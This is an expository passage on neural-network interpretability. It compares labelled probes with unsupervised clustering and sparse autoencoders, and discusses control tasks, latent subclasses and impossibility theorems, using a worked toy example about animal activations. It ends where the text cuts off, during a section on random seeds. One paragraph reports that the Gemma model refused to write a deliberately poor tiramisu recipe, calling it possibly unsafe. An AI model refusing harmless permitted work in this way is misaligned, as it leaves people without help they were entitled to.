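# Finding what a neural network represents without choosing the concepts first, and the risk of circular interpretation

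## Reading a network's internal states with and without labels

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside trained neural networks. It is needed because a programmer writes only a network's general layout, while an automatic training process sets its millions or billions of numbers without anyone assigning them meanings. To find out what a network's internal states represent, researchers can choose a concept in advance, such as a part of speech or the presence of a face, and test whether the states carry information about it. Alternatively, they can let an algorithm group the states without being given any concepts, then work out what the groups mean. Grouping first can reveal concepts that nobody thought to test for. But someone must then interpret the groups, and may end up confirming an interpretation with the same examples that suggested it.

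### Activations and probes

A neural network processes an input in stages called layers. For each input, a layer produces a list of numbers called its activation. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) mainly studied two small language models, in which this list had 512 or 1,024 numbers for every token (a word or a piece of one). Such a list can be treated as a point in space. Just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, 512 numbers fix a point in a 512-dimensional space, where distance and direction still make sense.

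Take an invented layer that produces only two numbers per input, and suppose that eight animal names give these activations:

| Input | Activation | Input | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1.0, 4.0) | wolf | (8.0, 4.1) |
| dog | (2.0, 4.2) | lion | (9.0, 3.9) |
| hamster | (1.2, 3.8) | shark | (8.4, 4.2) |
| goldfish | (1.8, 4.0) | eagle | (8.8, 4.0) |

The second number hardly varies. The first lies between 1 and 2 for four of the animals and between 8 and 9 for the rest.

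A probe is a small classifier that predicts a chosen label from activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, because they measure it without changing it. An analyst starts with a set of labeled inputs, here "pet" or "not a pet", feeds them to the network, and records the activation that each produces at some layer. The analyst then trains the probe on most of the pairs of activation and label, and measures its accuracy on the rest. A linear probe, the most common kind, computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, adds a constant, and picks a label based on the total.

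In the animal example, suppose the analyst holds back dog and wolf and trains a probe on the other six. A probe that computes 5 minus the first number, and answers "pet" when the result is positive, classifies all six correctly. Cat, for example, gets 4.0 and lion gets −4.0. The probe also classifies the held-out dog (3.0) and wolf (−3.0) correctly.

A linear probe's accuracy measures how accessible a piece of information is to a linear rule. Alain and Bengio point out that no layer can add information about the answer that the input lacked. A photograph of a lion already contains the information needed to identify the animal, but in a form that a simple classifier cannot use. Layers rearrange that information into a more convenient form. When Alain and Bengio placed probes throughout ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probe at the input got 99% of held-out images wrong and the probe after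 the last of the network's sixteen blocks got 31% wrong. Accuracy also depends on the probe, which may memorise which words carry which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that *control tasks*, which assign labels at random, help check for this.

### Decodable, used, represented

A successful probe supports the claim that a concept is decodable, meaning that a classifier can recover it from the activations. People often infer from this that the network uses the concept, meaning that its outputs would change if the information were different or missing. Belinkov, in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes the gap between the two claims to how probes are trained. Researchers train the network on one task, then train the probe separately on another, without involving the network's original task.

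Testing whether a network uses information requires an intervention, which means changing an activation and observing the network's behaviour. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe to detect a grammatical property in the language model BERT's activations, and deleted the directions the probe relied on. They repeated this until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common label, then had the rest of the model predict words from what remained. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for always guessing the same label, but deleting that information barely changed word prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. A probe could identify broad part of speech 92% of the time, and deleting that information cut word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Deleting the same number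 of random directions cut it only to 89.7%, so most of the drop came from removing the part-of-speech directions in particular.

In the runs behind the phrase result, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, deleting information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, while random deletion lowered it by 0.4. The effect is still small, but saying that BERT does not use phrase boundaries would be too strong.

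Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, studied small networks that closed nested brackets in the right order, a task whose correct solution is fully known. The nesting depth of each position could be decoded from the networks' internal states, but on the harder versions of the task, deleting the depth directions did not lower accuracy. Blocking the link through which a closing bracket draws information from its matching opener lowered accuracy by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, while blocking a random link lowered it by 0.014. Further interventions indicated that the depth and distance directions help to compute that link, so the depth directions should not simply be called unused. A deletion test can miss a use that runs through another part of the network. The networks also had only two layers, and the same gap between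 decodable and used information may not appear in large ones.

Activations can also influence a network's output when probes read little from them. In image networks that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that middle-layer activations for image patches containing objects influenced the answer, although probes could barely read the count from them. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the activations for those patches, but these activations no longer influenced the answer. Probe accuracy, whether high or low, therefore does not establish whether the network uses the information.

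Saying that a network *represents* a concept is a stronger claim still, because it means that some internal state stands in for the concept in the network's processing. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets out three criteria for representation that researchers can test with probes. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that together are sufficient. One is that the state helps cause robust behaviour related to the concept. Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink available at the printer's. A person who navigates with the map does nothing that concerns ink, so for that person it represents only streets.

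The pet probe shows only that the information can be decoded from the activations. Nobody has moved the cat's activation to (8.5, 4.0) to see what the network does next.

### Grouping activations without labels

An unsupervised analysis looks for structure in activations without using labels for the concepts sought. The simplest version is clustering, in which an algorithm groups activations that lie close together by some chosen measure of distance. Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, class clustering as the unsupervised counterpart of probing.

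K-means requires the number of clusters in advance. It starts with that many provisional centres, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. The aim is to minimise the sum of squared distances between points and their centres. If we ask for two clusters of animals and start with the centres on cat and dog, which is a poor choice, hamster joins cat, while goldfish, wolf, lion, shark and eagle join dog. The centres move to (1.1, 3.9) and roughly (6.3, 4.1). Dog and goldfish are now closer to the first centre, so they switch clusters. The centres move again, to (1.5, 4.0) and (8.55, 4.05), and the assignments stop changing. K-means has separated cat, dog, hamster and goldfish from wolf, lion, shark and eagle. This split matches the probe's exactly, but k-means gives the groups only generic names such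 as "cluster 0" and "cluster 1". *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) applies the same algorithm to every layer of models trained on program code.

Hierarchical clustering builds a tree by starting with every point as its own cluster and merging two clusters at each step. Ward's rule selects the pair whose merger adds least to the total squared distance between points and their cluster centres. Lion and eagle merge first. Cat then merges with hamster, dog with goldfish, and wolf with shark, and two more mergers produce the familiar groups of four. These six mergers add 1.4 to the total, while joining the two remaining groups would add another 99.4, which is a fair reason to stop at two clusters. Stopping at four would require an explanation of what lions share with eagles but not with wolves.

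Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, ran this procedure on BERT's activations for about 210,000 tokens of news text and cut the tree at 1,000 clusters. Three annotators looked at the words in 279 clusters from the final layer, along with the sentences they came from, and judged 243 of the clusters meaningful. Some of the groupings were finer than standard grammatical categories. For example, decimal numbers in percentages and in sums of money formed separate clusters, which were neighbours in the tree. Animals were grouped into land, sea and flying animals.

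### Sparse autoencoders

K-means and a cut through a tree both put each activation in exactly one group, which is awkward if a single activation reflects several things at once (a word can be a plural, a noun and a sports term). A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, instead describes each activation as a sum of a few ingredients drawn from a long list. It is itself a small neural network. One half, the encoder, turns an activation *x* into a larger set of unit values *c*, most of them zero. The other half, the decoder, assigns each unit a direction in activation space, multiplies the direction by the unit's value, and adds everything up to get a rebuilt activation *x̂*. A unit together with its direction is an SAE feature. Cunningham and colleagues trained theirs to minimise

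L(*x*) = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + α‖*c*‖₁

where the first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction, the second adds up the sizes of the unit values, and α sets how heavily they count. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the terms as complementary: the reconstruction error stops the encoder from inventing a tidy code that loses the original activation, and the sparsity penalty stops it from spreading every activation thinly over many units. The same book warns that a low value of L does not make the features interpretable. Nothing in the formula refers to meaning.

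The animal example shows the arithmetic with one unit instead of the thousands in a real SAE. Many versions, including the one in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), add a fixed starting point to the reconstruction. Here it is set by hand to (1.5, 4.0), the centre of the pets, and the unit's direction runs along the first axis. With no penalty, the best value for the unit would be the first number minus 1.5, or zero if that is negative. This gives 6.5 for wolf and 0.5 for dog. With α = 1, minimising L lowers these values by 0.5, which is half of α. Dog and goldfish drop to zero, so the unit is now zero for all four pets. Wolf drops to 6.0, and the SAE reconstructs it as (7.5, 4.0), while the true activation is (8.0, 4.1).

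The penalty that suppresses weak activity also makes the unit's estimates of strong activity too low. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) call this shrinkage in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. Their design avoids it by applying the penalty only to the part that selects which directions are active and using a separate part to estimate how active they are.

### From found structure to a label

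Clusters and SAE features are unlabelled when they are found. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, describe the SAE as an unsupervised probe and observe that people have to annotate its features instead of the training data. Someone still has to supply the concepts, and must do so again for every new SAE, whereas a labelled probing dataset can be used on many networks.

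The usual method is to collect the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and write down what they seem to have in common. For the unit above, these are lion (7.0), eagle (6.8), shark (6.4) and wolf (6.0), so either "wild animals" or "predators" would do as a label. To label a cluster, an annotator or a language model reads through its members. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) uses a language model to write a label of two to six words for each cluster from its most frequent tokens and a few examples of context. It treats these labels as hypotheses, and they play no part in the clustering. An auto-interpretability score measures how well a second model, the scorer, can tell which examples activate a feature from the label alone. Cunningham and colleagues computed this score as the correlation between predicted and actual activations. They report 0.55 for a feature labelled as the letter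 "W" and words that begin with it, and −0.11 for one labelled "actions performed by a subject or object".

With the eight animals, an annotator who reads "cat, dog, hamster, goldfish" will probably write "pets", using the same everyday knowledge that the first analyst used to label the inputs for the probe. Both analyses use the same eight activations and divide them into the same groups, and neither intervenes on the network. The first analyst supplied the word "pet" before fitting the probe, while the annotator supplied it after running k-means. What has k-means shown about this network that the probe had not?

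## The case for not choosing the concepts in advance

In the animal example, k-means added one thing to the probe's result: the split between pets and wild animals is prominent enough for an algorithm to find without looking for it. The case for unsupervised analysis rests on a different situation, in which nobody would have thought of training the pet probe at all. The argument runs as follows:

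1. A probe can find only a concept that someone has defined and labelled.
2. A network may use distinctions for which people have no word.
3. A probe may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer off the network.
4. An unsupervised analysis takes no concept labels.

Therefore, an unsupervised analysis can reveal what probing misses.

### Finding only what someone has labelled

Researchers have to define a concept precisely before they can label inputs for a probe. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, conclude that probing finds what researchers were already looking for and does not turn up the unexpected. They extend the point to Contrast-Consistent Search, which needs less supervision than an ordinary probe. This method looks for a direction in activation space that separates true statements from false ones by requiring the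 probabilities it assigns to be consistent with each other. It doesn't need labels for which statements are true, but researchers still have to decide to look for truth and build a dataset with clear positive and negative cases. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) likewise classes linear probes as tools for confirming known concepts.

An analyst can nevertheless learn something unplanned from a probe. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained a probe to tell human writing from ChatGPT's, then ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation. In the original dataset, the ChatGPT passages were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space, though nobody had labelled the passages for how they ended. The first premise is therefore true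 of what an analyst trains a probe to predict, but too strong as a claim about what the analyst can learn from it.

### Distinctions without a word

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) assumes that people and machines divide up the world differently, and illustrates this without trying to prove it. One illustration is the 37th move that AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, made in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised experts, and Hewitt and colleagues conjecture that it reflected a general pattern people have yet to describe. Their better evidence comes from chess, where Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters, all of them world champions in some form of the game. If players of that strength had something to learn, the concepts were probably new to chess.

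Sharkey and colleagues give a different kind of example. A small network trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 plus 5 makes 2) solved the task with a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into waves. Researchers understood this only in retrospect. But mathematicians had named the Fourier transform long before, so anyone who had thought of it could have probed for it. The example therefore supports a weaker premise, that a network may use distinctions an analyst would not think to test, and this premise is enough for the argument.

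The stronger version also causes trouble later on. If people have no word for a distinction, an annotator reading through a cluster will use the nearest familiar word. Hewitt and colleagues discuss a "sentiment neuron", a single unit whose activity tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. Calling it "sentiment" invites people to assume that it matches the human notion. Hewitt and colleagues would rather coin a new word, as a reminder that it probably differs from sentiment in ways nobody has worked out.

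Researchers tried this with Gemma, a language model. Gemma answered each of a set of instructions several times and scored its own answers, and the researchers trained a new word to stand for whatever the high-scoring answers had and the low-scoring ones lacked. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not good" in this new sense, Gemma refused, saying that the recipe might be unsafe. A person would more likely have given a flawed recipe, such as one without mascarpone. Refusals were among the answers that Gemma often scored lowest. The difference in average score was modest, 3.8 for "extremely good" answers and 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones. The researchers had also chosen the topic of quality themselves.

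They consider the objection that existing language can describe any concept if the description is long enough. They accept that this may be true and reply that a long description is awkward to reuse or to combine with other words. But an analyst who has a long description can use it to label examples and train a probe. Analysts can't probe for a concept if they don't know of it, and the lack of a word is only one possible reason they might not.

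### When the probe learns the task

When a probe identifies parts of speech accurately, the network's activations may encode them, or the probe may have memorised that "table" is usually a noun. Stanford NLP's *Designing and Interpreting Probes* compares this to training a classifier on a camera's photographs, where the classifier's success doesn't show that the camera has learned to classify images.

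Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised control tasks to measure this memorising. They assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and kept that tag for every occurrence of the word, so "table" might always be tagged as an adverb. The network cannot have learned these random assignments beforehand, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and remembering its tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

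They applied this to the first layer of ELMo, a language model that represents each word in its context. A linear probe competed with multilayer probes, which compute a set of intermediate values ("hidden units") before choosing a tag and can therefore learn more complicated rules. The figures are percentages, with selectivity in percentage points:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
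|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with a thousand hidden units beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on real parts of speech and by 21.6 points on random tags. Cutting the hidden units to ten barely lowered accuracy on the real task and removed much of the memorising. Even the linear probe, the simplest of the three, got 71.2% of the random tags right.

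Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe identified parts of speech slightly less accurately from ELMo's second layer than from its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but its selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4. Individual words may be easier to recognise from the first layer because it is closer to the input. Stanford NLP reports that a multilayer probe scored 97.1% on a baseline with random weights and 97.0% on ELMo's second layer. Although the accuracies were nearly equal, selectivity was 10.8 points higher for the trained network, which suggests that the probe relied less on recognising words there.

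*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to control tasks because they ignore context. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same random tag everywhere, which makes the task artificial and pure memorising the best strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model, and it scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether making the tags random guarantees that activations contain nothing helpful for the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, and reports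 that this does not require tuning the probe for selectivity.

The third premise therefore holds, most clearly for large probes, but using a smaller probe is part of the remedy. Unsupervised analysis has the same underlying problem. Activations carry a lot of information about which word is present, so a clustering algorithm may sort them by word even though it has no labels to memorise.

### Letting a probe form its own subclasses

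Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020) object in *Asking without Telling* that plain clustering tends to follow whatever varies most in the activations. Earlier analyses had mostly recovered individual words and word senses, and an analyst interested in grammar has no way to direct the clustering toward it. Ordinary probes can target grammar, but only through categories the analyst has already chosen.

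Their compromise, *latent subclass learning*, gives a probe a coarse yes-or-no task and lets it divide the "yes" cases however it likes. For example, they trained a probe to say whether a phrase was a named entity (a person, place, date, organisation and so on) without telling it which kind. The probe had 32 unnamed subclasses. For each input it computed 32 scores, *s*₁ to *s*₃₂, each a weighted sum of its input numbers, and combined them:

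P(yes) = *S* / (1 + *S*), where *S* = e^*s*₁ + e^*s*₂ + … + e^*s*₃₂

Training corrected only this single probability. The input then went to the subclass with the highest score.

With two subclasses, scores of 3 and −1 give *S* ≈ 20.5 and a probability of about 0.95. Swapping the scores gives the same probability but puts the input in the other subclass. The labels are consistent with both outcomes, so they do not determine which entities belong together.

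Nothing so far prevents the probe from putting every entity in one subclass. Michael and colleagues therefore added two penalties, one for using the subclasses unevenly across many inputs and one for spreading probability over several subclasses on a single input. In a trial on BERT's named entities, the probe with only the first penalty spread its probability over about 31 subclasses for a typical input. With only the second, it put everything in a single subclass. With both, it used the equivalent of seven equally large subclasses and gave nearly all the probability for each input to one of them, though its accuracy on the yes-or-no task fell from 96% to 88%.

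The subclasses matched some human categories well. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, ELMo scored 0.81 for persons and BERT 0.48, since BERT's subclasses mixed people with nationalities and places such as countries. For dates, BERT scored 0.70 and ELMo 0.38. Neither scored above 0.03 for events, laws or languages. Human annotators had separated cardinals ("three") from ordinals ("third"), but the subclasses for both networks grouped small cardinals, up to about seven, with the ordinals and kept larger numbers apart.

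They also looked at semantic roles, the parts that phrases play in the event a verb describes. The human scheme had the equivalent of 8.7 equally common roles, while the probe formed the equivalent of 18.7 equally common subclasses from BERT and 22.4 from ELMo. For an average "doer" phrase in BERT, 52% of the phrases in its subclass were also doers, but that subclass held only 17% of all doers, so the subclasses split the role more finely than the human scheme did. Michael and colleagues find this plausible because the main roles in the human scheme change their meaning from verb to verb.

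The splitting seems to depend on what the trained networks do with context, not only on the penalty for unevenness, which rewards the use of many subclasses. Under the same settings, BERT's named entities and phrase types yielded only about as many subclasses as the human schemes have, or slightly fewer. For semantic roles, BERT's word vectors without context yielded the equivalent of only 2.8. However, the overall match with the human roles was poor, at 0.24 for both networks and 0.26 for the word vectors, although a measure that corrects for chance put the word vectors close to zero.

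Michael and colleagues say their test has high specificity and low power. If a probe finds "person" without being given that category, the category is probably prominent in the activations, but failing to find it is only weak evidence that it is absent. A probe trained directly to predict the human-defined entity types from BERT's activations scored 0.87 overall, against about 0.5 for latent subclass learning. Much of the information about those types could therefore be decoded even where the subclasses did not match them. BERT also splits rare names into pieces, which may have obscured how it represents people.

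The method shows that reliance on labels is a matter of degree. An analyst can withhold the distinction between persons and dates but still decide that entities are what matters. Human categories also had a less obvious influence. The researchers compared trial subclasses with existing annotations when choosing how strong to make the penalties, so the annotations affected which version of the probe they used, even though the probe was never given them.

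### Known and unknown concepts

The fourth premise looks more secure for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), whose training uses no concept labels, though the designer's choices still affect what they find. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that SAEs are tools for discovering unknown concepts, even if they are less effective for acting on known ones. They call a concept known if the researcher supplies it at the start, as in "Does this text mention dogs?", and unknown if the analysis is supposed to return it, as in "What makes people engage with a headline?" An unknown concept in this sense may still be familiar. For example, a researcher may understand surprise without knowing beforehand that it predicts clicks. This version of the argument therefore does not require concepts that no human language can express.

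Headlines are one of Peng and colleagues' two main cases. Movva, who also co-wrote the position paper, and colleagues trained an SAE on embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent whole texts. They selected the features that best predicted how much engagement a headline received and had a language model label them. Each label became a hypothesis about what attracts readers. Peng and colleagues report that this produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, fitting a topic model or selecting directly from the embeddings, and that human raters found the hypotheses more helpful.

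In the other case, Lindsey and colleagues used a close relative of the SAE to study a language model as it completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, a feature for words that rhyme with "it" and a feature for "rabbit", the word that eventually ended the line, were both active. This suggested that the model chose its rhyme before writing the line, and interventions confirmed it. An analyst could have probed for "rabbit" at that point, but would have needed a reason to suspect that the model was representing it.

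Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAEs on known concepts. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and trained probes on activations from the language model Gemma-2-9B. Some probes used the activations directly, while others used up to 128 SAE features, chosen because they differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. If SAE features correspond to meaningful concepts, probes built from them should have an advantage when examples are few or labels are unreliable.

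Kantamneni and colleagues chose the best method for each task on one set of examples and measured it on another, to keep hindsight out of the comparison. They did this first with only ordinary methods to choose from, then with SAE probes added. With plenty of data, an SAE probe was chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered average performance. Adding them also didn't improve average performance when examples were scarce or one answer was much rarer than the other. SAE probes did no better than ordinary probes in a direct comparison on tasks where the researchers had deliberately corrupted some of the labels, and they often did worse when the test inputs differed in kind from the training inputs.

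In one of those failures, a feature labelled "mentions of living rooms" picked out English sentences containing that phrase almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, but it scored 0.64 on French translations. The researchers then had the phrase translated into 15 languages and found that the feature responded most to the English and not at all to the French. The feature tracked something closer to an English expression than to the concept in its label.

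Peng and colleagues attribute the poor results to the SAE's reconstruction, which loses some of the information in the original activation. A probe trained on the original can therefore use more information. They argue that such losses matter less in discovery, where the SAE only has to suggest a concept. A researcher can then label the headlines for that concept directly and check whether it predicts engagement, without using the SAE again. A feature that misses half the relevant headlines would be a bad detector but could still suggest a correct hypothesis.

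This answer works for finding hypotheses. Researchers can tell whether a concept is an input or an output before they see any results, so they can't reclassify a failed experiment afterwards. The claim also makes a falsifiable prediction, that SAEs will suggest better hypotheses than the alternatives, and the headline study tested it. But that study can only confirm facts about headlines and their readers, not whether the network that produced the embeddings represents surprise, or anything else, in the way the SAE divides it up. The couplet case does provide evidence about what a network represents, but the researchers needed interventions to get it.

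The distinction is a weaker defense of the claim that SAE features are the network's own concepts. Known concepts are useful for testing that claim because people can check the answers. If a feature that seemed to represent living rooms turns out to represent an English phrase, a feature that seems to represent something nobody has thought of may be just as misleading, and the mistake would be harder to catch. Kantamneni and colleagues are cautious about this argument because they allow that even a network's true concepts might give a probe only a slight advantage. Peng and colleagues welcome recent successes with known concepts but hold that failures there need not discourage anyone from using SAEs for discovery. Counting the successes while excusing the failures would protect the method from evidence against it.

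The evidence on discovery is mixed. Kantamneni and colleagues examined a standard dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, and found an SAE feature that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text. It also responded to sentences labelled grammatical, many of which were in fact ungrammatical. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, the majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels. An ordinary linear probe could also pick out mislabelled sentences, just as one had picked out the punctuation in ChatGPT's writing. But in both cases the researchers first noticed the problem with an SAE, and went back to the probe knowing what they hoped to see. On the mislabelled sentences, the single SAE feature also matched the language models' labels considerably more often than the linear probe did.

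Two such cases are not enough to show which method discovers more. A fairer test would be to hide a known concept and see which method recovers it. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes a step toward such a test, in which researchers removed one class, a fish called the tench, from a set of photographs and trained an SAE on the rest. The results suggested that the SAE could at least detect the missing class. However, the researchers added the tench photographs back to choose which of the SAE's units to examine.

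## What an unsupervised analysis still decides beforehand

The fourth premise, that an unsupervised analysis takes no concept labels, is true of k-means and of SAE training. But before either algorithm can start, the analyst must choose which activations to give it and what counts as a good result, so the groups don't come from the network alone.

Compare two analyses of language models. One is the clustering of BERT by Dalvi and colleagues. For the other, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight SAEs on the model GPT-2 Small. Neither team used concept labels, but both had to settle the following:

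| Decision | Clustering BERT | SAEs for GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | About 210,000 tokens of news text | 300 million tokens of web text |
| Layer | The final layer, for the clusters that people judged | Layer 8 |
| Measure of closeness | Squared distance, through Ward's rule | Squared distance between activation and reconstruction |
| Number of groups | 1,000 clusters | 768 to 98,304 features |
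| Sparsity | One cluster per token | About 35 to 44 active features per token |
| Assumed shape of a concept | A compact group within a tree of larger groups | A direction that adds to other directions |

Some of these decisions, such as the choice of text, have obvious effects. Dalvi and colleagues found separate clusters for percentages and sums of money, which they would have been unlikely to find using a collection of love poems. The effect of the distance measure is harder to notice.

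### What counts as close

Take the eight animals and multiply the second number of every activation by 100. Cat moves from (1.0, 4.0) to (1.0, 400), hamster from (1.2, 3.8) to (1.2, 380), and so on. No information is lost, since dividing by 100 restores the original numbers. But k-means minimises the sum of squared distances to the cluster centres, and the best division into two clusters is now a different one:

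| Division | Sum on the original scale | Sum after multiplying |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, dog, hamster, goldfish / wolf, lion, shark, eagle | 1.4 | 1,301 |
| Hamster, lion, cat, goldfish, eagle / wolf, dog, shark | 94.8 | 481 |

The new division separates animals whose second number was originally 4.0 or less from those above it. An annotator who read "wolf, dog, shark" would probably still come up with a label, perhaps "animals that bite".

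Nobody can tell from the eight activations which scale is right. A common remedy is to rescale all the numbers to have the same spread. For these animals, that multiplies the second number by about 27 relative to the first. The split between pets and wild animals is still the best, but only narrowly, with a sum of 98 against 106 for the division that puts dog with the wild animals. But equal spread is also a choice, because it gives a number that hardly varies as much weight as one that varies a lot.

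The network's behaviour doesn't determine the scale either. An engineer could multiply the second number by 100 inside the network and divide the next layer's weights for it by 100 without changing any output. The weights might suggest how much each number matters to the next layer, but an analyst who consults them is using more than the activations.

### Two impossibility results

Jon Kleinberg studied what happens after someone has fixed the distances. *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* (2002) considers any rule that takes the distances between points and returns a division into clusters. Kleinberg proposed three conditions for such a rule:

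- **Scale invariance:** multiplying every distance by the same factor does not change the division.
- **Richness:** for every possible division, some set of distances produces it.
- **Consistency:** shrinking distances within clusters and stretching distances between clusters does not change the division.

Kleinberg proved that no rule can meet all three conditions for a set of two or more points, although each sounds reasonable. If a rule did meet them, then by richness some set of distances would make it put each of the eight animals in its own cluster, and another set would make it put all eight together. We can shrink the first set by a common factor until every distance is smaller than its counterpart in the second set. By scale invariance, the animals stay in separate clusters. We can then stretch each distance until it equals its counterpart. This only moves animals in different clusters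 further from each other, so by consistency they still stay in separate clusters. But the distances now match the second set, for which the rule puts all eight together, which is a contradiction.

Useful clustering is still possible under the theorem, because a rule can meet any two of the conditions. A rule that joins all animals less than 1 apart, directly or through a chain of neighbours, is not scale-invariant. K-means with two clusters fails richness, because it can never return three. The theorem does not cover the rescaling above, because multiplying only one coordinate changes some distances more than others, while scale invariance concerns multiplying every distance by the same factor. Kleinberg takes the distances as given, so choosing a distance is a further decision, in addition to choosing which conditions the rule will fail.

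Locatello and colleagues proved a comparable result about learned representations in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019). A representation is disentangled if each of its numbers tracks one of the independent factors behind the data, such as an object's colour or size. They proved that if there are two or more independent factors, infinitely many other sets of factors could have produced exactly the same data. Each factor in these other sets depends on all the original ones.

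Suppose colour and size are independent and each follows a standard bell curve. The same is then true of their sum and their difference, each divided by √2. A learning algorithm given only the images can't determine whether they vary in colour and size or in these two mixtures.

The proof places no limit on how the factors turn into data, but adding one can make the factors recoverable. If the data are linear mixtures of independent factors, and at most one factor follows a bell curve, independent component analysis can recover the factors, though not their order or scale. So unsupervised learning can recover the right factors, but only if its assumptions about the model and the data are true.

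### The shape an autoencoder assumes

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, apply this lesson to SAEs. They examine the region of activation space where a unit can be active, because a unit can match a concept only if that region has the same shape as the concept.

Each unit in a standard SAE, called a ReLU SAE, computes a weighted sum and replaces negative results with zero, so it is active only on one side of a flat boundary. A JumpReLU SAE, which sets values below a learned threshold to zero, also has flat boundaries. Suppose the invented layer gave ferret (5.0, 4.0) and parrot (5.2, 4.0), between the pets and the wild animals. No straight line has these two alone on one side, so no ReLU unit could respond only to them. K-means with three clusters would easily separate them from the other animals.

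A TopK SAE keeps the *k* largest unit values for each input and sets the rest to zero. Because units compete to be among those *k*, the regions where they are active can have more flexible shapes. But every input gets the same number of active units, which suits concepts that all need the same number of dimensions.

Hindupur and colleagues tested this on synthetic two-dimensional data in which a straight line could separate only some of the clusters from the rest. They scored each unit from 0 to 1, where 1 means the unit was active for every member of a cluster and nothing else. ReLU and JumpReLU units scored 1 on a cluster that a line could separate and never more than 0.5 on one that it couldn't. In another test, where each cluster had between 6 and 126 dimensions, a TopK SAE captured 80% of a cluster's variation only when *k* exceeded that cluster's number of dimensions.

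Hindupur and colleagues then designed an SAE called SpaDE, whose units respond to an activation's distance from a learned point. It scored 1 on both kinds of two-dimensional cluster. On activations from DINOv2, an image model, its best units also matched the photographs' categories more closely than the other designs' best units did. However, the invented clusters were round clouds, which suit a design based on distance, and the researchers acknowledge that SpaDE assumes distance separates concepts. They also tested only concepts that exclude one another. The experiments show that the assumed shape matters, but not which shape suits the concepts in a large language model.

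*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes methods that treat a concept as a direction from those that treat it as a point. With directions, a reconstruction is a sum of non-negative amounts of each and can extend as far as those amounts allow. A reconstruction from points is a weighted average, so it must stay inside the region the points enclose. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A method based on directions can capture the circle with a few directions whose plane contains it, while one based on points can place points around it. An annotator would label axes in the first case and points in the second, even though the circle is the same.

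### Different seeds and different sizes

Even after an analyst has made every decision in the table, training starts from random numbers determined by a seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on one layer of the language model Pythia-160M. They used the same text in the same order and changed only the seed.

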